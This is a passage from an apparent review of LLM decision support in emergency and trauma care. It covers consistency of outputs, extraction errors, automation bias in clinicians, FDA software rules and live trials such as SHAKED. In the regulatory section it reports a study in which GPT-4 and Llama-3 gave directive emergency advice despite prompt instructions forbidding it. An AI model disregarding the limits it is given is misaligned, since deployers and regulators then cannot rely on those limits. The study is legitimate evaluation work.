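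The Mount Sinai team ran matched cases ten times, and 80.4% of the groups of ten stayed in one response category. Some of the others switched between safe and harmful choices. The percentage depends heavily on the number of runs. If every case had a 2.2% chance of an odd answer on each run, about 80% of groups of ten would be consistent, compared with about 96% of groups of two. The 80.4% therefore can't be compared directly with the German figure of 23% unless both tests used the same number of runs and the same definition of a change. Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety, because all ten answers in a group can be harmful.

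### What fixed code removes

Code that applies a fixed rule gives the same advice whenever it receives the same findings. The NEXUS code has no input for race, insurance or the number of earlier visits, so these details cannot affect the result. It also does not process the text of the note, so neither the note's tone nor an unsafe instruction in it can change the advice.

The LLM that extracts the findings still reads the text, so all three kinds of variation can affect the values it passes to the code. A rule can magnify that variation. Suppose a patient has none of the five NEXUS findings, and on each run the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting each one as present. The chance that a run advises imaging is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Two runs then give different advice about 9% of the time, although they differ on any given finding only about 2% of the time.

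If a patient has exactly one finding and the model overlooks it on 1% of runs, two runs disagree only about 2% of the time. These less frequent disagreements are more dangerous because one of the two runs clears a patient who needs imaging.

Wording affects extraction, as seen with the Dutch shorthand for nausea in Schipper and colleagues' test. An easy way to test a trauma tool for this would be to have an LLM write several versions of each of Xiang and colleagues' 400 synthetic notes, keeping the findings the same. Differences in the extracted values would then come from the wording or from random variation, and running the tool a few times on each version would separate the two.

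Nobody seems to have tested whether stigmatising details affect how models extract trauma findings. The risk is probably greatest when a note is vague. If a man with a long psychiatric history is described as "not quite himself" after a fall, the model might attribute this to his illness and record his alertness as normal. Vera Zúñiga's requirement that the model quote the note for every finding would not prevent this, but it would let the doctor see the words the model based the value on.

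Deleting such details before the model reads the note would be a mistake, because a decision rule may depend on them. Jarrett and colleagues classed the phrase "Heroin, last use today" as stigmatising, but for a patient with a neck injury it may be the only evidence of intoxication, one of the five NEXUS criteria.

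## What a clinician's check catches and misses

Supporters of LLM tools often respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, expect clinicians to supply the findings that a note leaves out. By this argument, a tool that misses some injuries can still be safe, because the doctor will notice the mistake and order the scan.

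A doctor's check catches an error only if four conditions hold. The doctor must look at the output, which doesn't happen if they have stopped opening the tool. They must also know the facts of the case. A doctor who has just examined the patient does, but a senior doctor who signs off a junior's patients may know only what is in the note, which is all the tool had. The doctor must have enough time to compare the output with the facts, and must be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. If each condition holds for 90% of the tool's errors, independently of the others, the doctor catches about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

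### Discharge papers from a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026, reports a randomised trial that counted the errors emergency doctors caught and missed. The researchers randomised 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department. For one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the papers and a doctor reviewed them. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional papers and 58 with LLM drafts. Families in the two groups understood the papers about equally well.

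Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which suggests that they were reading them. But how much they caught depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the draft | Number | Doctors fixed | Remained in the final papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers of errors are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 60% to 95% for the unsupported statements and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, although several errors may have come from the same draft or doctor.

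Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about discharge papers, but 58 LLM-assisted cases are too few to rule out serious errors in up to 5% of such cases. Discharge papers are also written after the decision about whether to scan a child, so an error in them could not change that decision.

The 48 edited drafts are weak evidence about safety, because doctors edit for many reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details. They also turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. A doctor can therefore rework a draft heavily and still miss a factual error. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited output with the final record, which would reveal the errors that nobody corrected.

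### Why plausible substitutions get through

An unsupported statement stands out to a doctor who saw the child, because the doctor doesn't remember what it describes. A wrong expansion is harder to notice, because it appears where the doctor expects an expansion and is usually about the right subject.

Suppose a note on a child's head injury reads "No change in LOC since arrival". LOC can stand for loss of consciousness or level of consciousness, and here it must mean level. If a model writes "no loss of consciousness since the injury", the sentence would fit in almost any head-injury record. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to go back to the original note and work out what the abbreviation meant. The mistake matters for PECARN because the note doesn't mention whether the child blacked out, yet the tool now records loss of consciousness as absent.

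More generally, people are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Doctors checking a trauma tool's output are probably also better at noticing invented findings than overlooked ones. An invented episode of vomiting is easy to question, but an overlooked one appears as "vomiting: absent", which is a common and believable entry. Doctors may therefore catch errors that cause needless scans more often than errors that cause missed injuries. No published study seems to have measured this for trauma findings, so it remains an inference from discharge papers.

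An omission can be even harder to catch if the output has no line for the missing item. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which physicians used AI-written text in their final note 57% of the time. Missing details were the main remaining concern.

### When the model gives a doctor wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since tested it in medicine by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

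*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

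Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose recommendations were altered in half the cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the altered recommendations because they include the three cases in which the second group's recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it got only about 62% of the altered cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

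However, this gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two. Even a physician who completely ignored the flawed advice would tend to score below one who received good advice, so automation bias explains only part of the gap.

The simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in *Cognitive reshaping* did have such a baseline. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved without AI advice. This is better evidence that wrong advice itself causes harm.

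Experience seems to protect doctors only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

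In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, more training also had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), though only 20 residents took part. Both results are a concern for emergency departments, where junior doctors see many of the injured patients.

One large experiment seems to show that qualified doctors resist wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, with predictions from an image model that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians also saw an explanation written by an LLM. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, with or without the explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed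 Patient*, an article about it from Columbia University's DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

But wrong advice could hardly have made these physicians much less accurate, because without AI their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases. The 623 laypeople in the same project had an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole, and were right about 70% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when an LLM explained a wrong prediction. An emergency doctor deciding about a head injury is also usually right without help, so bad advice can do more damage than it could with these physicians.

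Expertise probably still helps. When Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, the students relied on the AI more.

### The trial with Korean emergency doctors

Ahn, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, ran a randomised trial with 118 doctors who had worked in an emergency department within the previous three years. The doctors wrote diagnoses for three cases in which chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease or Crohn's disease had suddenly worsened. One group had no AI, another saw an LLM system's suggestions, and the third saw the suggestions with the supporting rationale.

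Doctors who had the system agreed with it more than unaided doctors did. Emergency specialists also rated the aided doctors' diagnoses as slightly more appropriate, at 4.07 versus 3.99 on a five-point scale (p = 0.046).

The trial could not test whether doctors would catch a wrong suggestion, because the system apparently made none. Four faculty members had reviewed its output beforehand, found that 54% matched clinical guidelines, and judged the other 46% clinically valid. Doctors could therefore have copied the advice without checking it and done just as well.

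Showing doctors the rationale did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or willingness to accept the advice. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes a written rationale will prompt doctors to check more carefully.

### Doctors with a model against doctors alone

Several studies have nevertheless found that doctors do better work with a model than without one. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes for 50 cases, both by hand and with an LLM's draft. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the assisted notes scored higher for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5), completeness, conciseness and clinical usefulness. Writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds per note.

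Completeness, however, fell from 4.34 in the unedited drafts to 4.23 in the edited versions, so the physicians may have cut some useful information. Half a minute is also very little time to check a note against the patient's record.

In Kyoto, by contrast, the doctors' review clearly improved the documents. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised eye doctors to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from scratch or from an LLM's drafts. The 17 who finished wrote better documents in most respects when they edited drafts than when they started from scratch, and the unedited drafts were the worst. The system used a small, fast model, so the doctors may have had more to fix. Editing did not reliably save time: summaries took about a minute less and referral letters about a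 minute more, and both differences could be due to chance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations, tested whether doctors had simply adopted its assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had used PreA from those of doctors who had not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not detect copying if PreA's assessment usually matched what the doctor would have written anyway. It also does not show what the doctors did when PreA was wrong.

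The check can also run in the other direction, as when the model in Narang and colleagues' study exposed 34 errors by human reviewers.

Better average results are compatible with automation bias, because a good model is right far more often than it is wrong. The laypeople in the skin study illustrate this. With LLM explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. Each person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, so the average change was:

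(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 percentage points

People who respond like this gain on average if the AI is right more than 61% of the time (21.1 / 34.5), a threshold most tools would easily exceed.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety in trauma care, however, because so few patients have a serious injury. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients are seriously injured, and a tool leads doctors to skip 50 needless scans but miss two more of those injuries. The share of correct decisions rises by 4.8 percentage points, but the share of injuries missed rises by 20 points. Trials of trauma tools therefore need to report outcomes for seriously injured patients separately.

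### How many missed injuries remain

A simple formula connects the tool's errors to what reaches the patient:

remaining misses = tool's miss rate × (1 − share of misses the doctor catches)

In the Turkish head-injury study, ChatGPT advised no scan for 13 of the 143 children who had a bad outcome, a miss rate of 9.1%. The two catch rates from the discharge-paper trial give very different results for every 1,000 such children:

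| Doctor's catch rate | Children still missed |
|---|---|
| No check | 91 (9.1%) |
| 27%, as for wrong abbreviations | 66 (6.6%) |
| 82%, as for unsupported statements | 17 (1.7%) |

These figures are only illustrative because they combine the miss rate from one task with catch rates from another, and correcting a sentence in a discharge letter differs from overruling advice against a scan. Given the uncertainty in the catch rates, the results range from 45 to 81 children in the middle row and from 5 to 37 in the last row.

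The Turkish data also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate for the same task. Of the 13 children ChatGPT missed, three to seven had at least one of four alarming signs, such as a seizure. A doctor who overruled ChatGPT only for those signs would have caught 23% to 54% of the misses, leaving 42 to 70 children per 1,000 still missed. The other missed children looked less alarming, and a doctor may well have agreed with ChatGPT about them. In general, the patients a tool misses are likely to be harder than average for doctors too, so a catch rate measured on ordinary errors may be too high.

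The formula also assumes that the doctor only corrects mistakes, but a doctor can overrule good advice too. If doctors wrongly cancelled 1% of the scans that the tool correctly recommended for these children, about nine more per 1,000 would go without a scan.

Checking is harder in practice than in any of these experiments because errors are rarer. The researchers in Pakistan altered half of one group's recommendations, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. If a tool with ChatGPT's sensitivity and specificity were used where 1% of children have a serious injury, only about one in 450 of its "no scan" recommendations would be wrong. A doctor could follow the advice for months without seeing an error, and would have good reason to start checking less.

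At one minute each, checking those recommendations would take about seven and a half hours for every wrong one among them. If the doctor recognised only 27% of the wrong ones, catching a single missed injury would take about 27 hours. An emergency department is unlikely to keep that up, so what the doctor sees during that minute matters a great deal.

### Three ways to arrange the check

The simplest design shows the doctor only the final advice. A doctor who reads "CT not recommended" can check it only against their overall impression of the patient, and the message looks the same whether or not the patient needs a CT.

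Another design lists each finding beside the sentence it came from in the note. A doctor who sees "loss of consciousness: absent" next to "No change in LOC since arrival" has a fair chance of noticing the problem without searching the note. If the tool found no sentence about a finding, the list should show it as unknown, so the doctor can spend their minute on the items that need attention. Vera Zúñiga's system already collects the quotations such a list needs.

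The quotation has to come from the note itself. An explanation written by the model is more output for the doctor to check, and it can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. In the skin study, which compared four kinds of display, primary care physicians' accuracy improved least with LLM explanations, though the differences could be due to chance. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

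In the remaining design, the doctor decides before seeing the tool's advice. The table compares how each design would handle typical errors of a trauma tool. Its entries come from reasoning, because no published trial seems to have compared all three designs.

| Error | Final advice only | Findings beside their sources | Doctor decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool invents a finding | The doctor sees an unexpected recommendation to scan | The quoted sentence is missing or doesn't fit | The tool disagrees with the doctor |
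| The tool records a real finding as absent | Looks like any other all-clear | Visible if the tool quotes the sentence it misread | The tool disagrees, if the doctor noticed the finding |
| Nobody wrote the finding down | Looks like any other all-clear | Appears as unknown | The doctor may remember it from the examination |
| The tool leaves out an injured region | Nothing to see | Nothing to see | The doctor may already have planned that scan |

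To test whether the order of decisions matters, Xu and colleagues had half of the physicians give a diagnosis, see the AI's prediction and answer again. The other half made their first diagnosis with the prediction visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But when the prediction came first with an LLM explanation, the share of physicians the team classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. The team recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

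The evidence for this advice is limited. The team divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is about four people. The measure is also crude, because it counted physicians as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right too. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time unaided and sees two or three wrong predictions has about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong without deferring to the AI. This problem adds a lot of noise, although random assignment should spread it evenly over both orders.

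There is still a good argument for letting the doctor decide first, because the tool then acts as a second reader. Suppose a doctor alone misses 5% of injured patients, the tool misses 9.1%, and their errors are independent. Then both would miss the same injured patient about 0.5% of the time. If the doctor changes course after half of the tool's correct warnings, the share of injured patients missed falls from 5% to 2.7%. The benefit would be smaller if the doctor and the tool tended to miss the same patients.

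This design would produce many false warnings. With ChatGPT's accuracy and a 1% rate of injury, only about 1.5% of its recommendations to scan would be for a child with a serious injury. A doctor who had already decided against a scan would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. The design therefore needs a tool with far better specificity, or a rule such as PECARN that lets doctors observe many children instead of scanning them.

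The designs can also be combined. The doctor could record a decision, see the list of findings only if the tool's recommendation differs or the tool has marked something as unknown, and then confirm or change the decision. A hospital could test any of these designs on simulated patients by planting errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

### What US law expects of the check

US law gives the clinician's check a formal role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

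Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Under criterion 4, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

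FDA does not accept that an independent review is realistic in an emergency, so a tool that reads notes and applies NEXUS may not meet Criterion 4, even though its reasoning is easy to show. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version FDA reissued on 29 January, shows that the agency excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently. The agency counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice prompted it as automation bias.

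In one of its examples, FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain. If the software does the same for acute back pain from trauma, FDA treats it as a device and will oversee it.

However, FDA has not defined "time-critical". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the agency moved this limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 without specifying which decisions it covers. A developer could argue that a child whom doctors may watch for four to six hours is not a time-critical case. The back-pain example suggests this argument would be risky, and the National Law Review reaches a similar conclusion about tools for urgent settings in general.

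The FDA guidance also recommends that software support review by identifying its intended patients and inputs, summarising how the developer validated it, and flagging missing or unexpected data to the user. CDR-Agent's published NEXUS script would not meet the last recommendation, because its output does not show which findings were missing.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside these rules for a different reason. Their makers state that they are not for medical advice, so FDA does not regulate them as devices, regardless of what doctors ask them. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep such models within the limits for unregulated software. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 not to give specific diagnostic or treatment directives, especially for time-critical decisions. They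 then asked about each of five emergencies, including cardiac arrest, sepsis and stroke, five times.

GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 of its answers and Llama-3 in 13. Adding 48 examples from FDA's earlier guidance did not change the overall rates. Neither model gave device-like advice in its final answers to questions about preventive care. The team judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but an instruction in the prompt did not keep these older models within the legal category of non-device software. Code that can output only a fixed list of findings and a rule's result would limit a tool far more reliably, although a tool for urgent decisions could still count as a device.

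In the European Union, an LLM falls under medical device law if its provider intends it to influence clinical decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The provider must then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks under the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act also applies. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that general-purpose models fit this system badly, because a provider has to define the risks of a model that can do far more than its medical task. European rules also require providers to assess and validate updates in a controlled way, so a provider could not simply replace the model behind a trauma tool with a newer one.

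## Trials in working emergency departments

Most of the evidence on LLM tools comes from stored records, invented notes and simulated patients. In trials on real shifts, researchers can also see how often doctors open a tool and what happens to their patients.

### Four weeks with SHAKED

Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, developed SHAKED, a decision support system that uses several LLMs. It analyses each patient's history, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and warns of patients who may deteriorate. It also helps doctors prioritise CT scans, according to AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), an account from the hospital's American supporters.

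*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a prospective *Nature Medicine* study of the SHAKED system. The researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had SHAKED. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

The tool did not measurably speed up care. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED (p = 0.077), but the implied 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer.

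In July, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported larger gains, citing the developers' estimate that SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. These figures may cover different months or parts of the visit, so they do not strictly contradict the study. The study is still better evidence because it had a comparison unit.

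The supporters' account also describes a young woman who seemed to be having a stroke. SHAKED flagged a recent dental procedure, a specialist diagnosed inflamed gums, and the team avoided an emergency CT. A similar flag could delay treatment for a patient who really was having a stroke, and one successful case can't show how often such delays would occur.

Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor opened it (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't) were also 28% lower with each further hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 21% of patients after four hours and 7% after eight.

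Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the pattern within a shift, but it explains a decline over four weeks less well, since doctors rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the suggestions added little to what they already knew. They remained more interested in help with radiology consultations, for which the odds of use were about three times as high.

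A tool helps less when doctors use it for fewer patients. In the earlier example of a tool acting as a second reader, the share of injured patients missed fell from 5% to 2.7%. If doctors used that tool for 68% of patients, regardless of risk, the share would be 3.4%. At 30% use, it would be 4.3%.

### What an early live study is for

Yesil describes the evaluation as a DECIDE-AI stage 1 trial. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early, small studies in which an AI tool's advice affects the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries (*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, 2022).

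Such a study is meant to check whether the tool is useful on a small scale, look for safety problems, examine how people work with it, and prepare for larger trials. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which come before the large phase 3 trials that test whether a drug works.

The SHAKED study met that standard. It revealed a decline in use that no test on stored records could have found, and the designers of a larger trial can now plan for it. Four weeks was probably also long enough to reveal a common and serious fault, such as advice that harmed one patient in 20, but it was too short to reveal a rare one.

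### What "no adverse events" can prove

If each patient has a chance *p* of an adverse event, the chance that *n* patients have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of 1,138 patients has an event, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.26%, or about one in 380.

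The upper bound for the tool itself is higher, because many of the 1,138 patients were in the unit without SHAKED, and doctors in the SHAKED unit did not use it for every patient. If half of the patients were in the SHAKED unit and doctors used the tool for half of those, it could have influenced the care of about 285 patients, and the upper bound would be about 1.1%.

Even the 1.1% figure is weak evidence about missed injuries. If one in 100 of those 285 patients had a serious injury, only about three did. ChatGPT missed 9.1% of the children with bad outcomes in the Turkish head-injury study, and a tool with that miss rate would catch all three 75% of the time (0.909³).

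The rating of 99 out of 100 outputs has the same limitation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to almost 100%, and if 1% of patients were seriously injured, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

A count of adverse events also reflects the work of the whole department. If a doctor ignores dangerous advice from the tool, the adverse event is prevented, so the count can stay at zero even though the tool makes mistakes. Researchers can count a missed injury only if they learn of it, which may take weeks if the patient has gone home.

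Mower and colleagues dealt with the last problem in their validation of the NEXUS head CT rule. They interviewed 368 patients with head injuries three months after doctors had sent them home without a scan, and reviewed their records. Twelve had since had a scan, and none had an injury or had needed neurosurgery.

### The number of injured patients a safety claim needs

Sensitivity is measured only in injured patients, so a study needs enough of them to show that a tool rarely misses injuries. Mower and colleagues required in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity exceed 99%. They argue that at about this level, the risk from missed injuries approaches the risk of fatal cancer from the extra scans.

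A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the number of injured patients *n*, with no misses, has to satisfy:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.025, which gives *n* = 368

(The 3/*n* rule puts the whole 5% at one end and would give 299.) The table shows how the number grows with the target, assuming the tool misses nobody.

| Lower limit for sensitivity | Injured patients needed | Patients to enrol if 1% are injured |
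|---|---|---|
| 98% | 183 | 18,300 |
| 99% | 368 | 36,800 |
| 99.5% | 736 | 73,600 |

A single miss raises the requirement for the 99% target from 368 injured patients to about 555.

Establishing a lower limit of 99% for negative predictive value also requires 368 patients, but these are patients the tool clears, nearly all of whom are uninjured. A busy department could find that many within weeks, which is another reason to distrust a safety claim based on negative predictive value alone.

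The NEXUS team needed four Californian hospitals and almost ten years, from April 2006 to December 2015, to find 420 patients who died of a head injury or needed surgery, intubation or monitoring of the pressure inside the skull. The rule missed none of them, which gave a lower confidence limit of 99.1% for its sensitivity. It missed eight of the broader group of 767 patients with significant injuries. The lower limit for that group was 98.0%, so the rule would not have met the same target.

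Larger studies can also reveal misses that smaller ones were unlikely to find. In the original study of the Canadian CT Head Rule, the rule flagged all 44 patients who needed neurosurgery, but the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity was 92%. When Mower and colleagues applied the rule's five high-risk items to 111 patients who needed neurosurgery, the items missed three. One of the three had neither of the medium-risk factors, so the full rule would have missed him too.

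The NEXUS data also show how a default for missing findings can make a rule miss patients it should flag. In four of the 420 patients, doctors had recorded no item as present. The rule flagged these patients only because the team counted items as abnormal when nobody could assess them. A default like CDR-Agent's would have cleared all four. Sensitivity would still have been high, at 99.0%, but its lower confidence limit would have been about 97.6%.

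A hospital could test an LLM tool in the same way without putting anyone at risk. Every patient in the NEXUS analysis had a scan, whatever the rule advised. The hospital could store the tool's advice without showing it to the doctor, then compare it with the scans and later outcomes. Mower and colleagues recommend using their rule only after a doctor has decided that a scan is indicated, so doctors can use it to cancel scans but not to add any. For an LLM tool used that way, the patients whom doctors scan are the right group to study.

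Ten years is too long to spend testing a technology that suppliers replace within months. But the four hospitals averaged about 11 patients each per year who needed neurosurgical intervention, so 34 similar hospitals could reach 368 such patients in about a year. If they saved each note as it stood when the doctor ordered the scan, they could also rerun the test on the same notes whenever the supplier changed the model.

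### Naming the diagnosis at triage

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with doctors on the real emergency records of randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It is the best-known recent comparison of this kind, and *Science* published the final version in April 2026.

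The model and two doctors received the nurse's note and the information available at triage, such as the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written each one, and they could seldom tell.

Epocrates reports that in the 76 published cases, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients (51), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the doctors. In the earlier version, which had 79 cases, the gap narrowed as more information arrived. By admission, the model scored 79.7% and the doctors 75.9% and 68.4%.

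The result is impressive, especially for a 2024 model working from unedited records. It suggests that a current model could help a doctor think of a diagnosis they had overlooked, but it provides almost no evidence that a doctor could safely skip a scan on a model's advice.

One reason is that the study included only patients the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, but a tool that rules out injuries is mainly for patients who might go home.

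A list of possible diagnoses is not enough to decide whether a patient with a head injury needs a CT scan. A model that lists "bleed inside the skull" for every head injury will never miss a bleed, but it doesn't help the doctor decide which patients to scan. If it lists only the most likely diagnoses, it will be right about most patients with concussion but may miss the few with a bleed.

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, points out that emergency doctors deliberately list dangerous conditions ahead of likelier, harmless ones. A doctor limited to five diagnoses for chest pain would include a heart attack before heartburn, and would lose marks whenever the cause turned out to be heartburn. Panthagani argues that the share of deadly conditions missed would be a more useful measure. The two doctors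 compared with the AI were also specialists in internal medicine, who have less practice at working from a triage note.

Brodeur and colleagues measured how often an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but they used 18 teaching cases rather than the emergency records. The model listed 92% of these diagnoses in the median case, and 62% or fewer in a quarter of cases. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real advantage.

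The team calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept and notes that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, admission and immediate treatment than the exact diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, says the technology may be ready for use. Reich, who was not involved in the study, says the open question is how to introduce it so that it improves care.

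A smaller study, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, came closer to emergency practice. It enrolled 32 consecutive adults while they were in the department in early 2024, and compared the model with emergency physicians on which tests to order and whether to admit. This was a feasibility study. If the rate of serious injury were 1%, a sample of 32 patients would most likely include no cases.

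### How little of the live evidence concerns LLMs

Emergency departments have used other kinds of AI for years. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. Twenty reported some form of real-world evaluation, but only eight of those tested a tool live or prospectively. Seven relied entirely on past records.

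Many of the tools were conventional statistical models that predict risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Saleem and colleagues write that prospective emergency evaluations of generative LLMs "remain scarce". The SHAKED study has appeared since their search ended, but eight live or prospective studies in a decade is a small number, even for conventional models.

The review also found that adoption depended more consistently on how well a tool fitted the department's records and routines than on its algorithm's accuracy. SHAKED followed this pattern, since doctors used it less and less even though reviewers approved of nearly all the sampled outputs.

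In a much larger study, Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated a tool in routine use that recommends an urgency level to the triage nurse. The tool is not an LLM, as JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* points out. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with the tool, and that patients moved through the department faster.

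The study covered 174,648 visits at three sites, according to iatroX, a company that writes about medical AI. The share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, which means they still missed 16.9%. The median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78.8% to 83.1%, a study needs about 1,300 critical-care patients before the department starts using the tool and 1,300 after. If 2% of visits involve such patients, the study must cover about 130,000 visits.

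Taylor's team could calculate sensitivity because hospitals record which patients go on to need critical care, whatever the nurse decided at triage. Other changes in the departments could have contributed to the improvement. The evaluation was also not fully independent. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of the tool, TriageGO, lists several employees of the diagnostics company Danaher as authors, and some of the same people worked with Taylor.

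### What a trial of scan decisions would have to count

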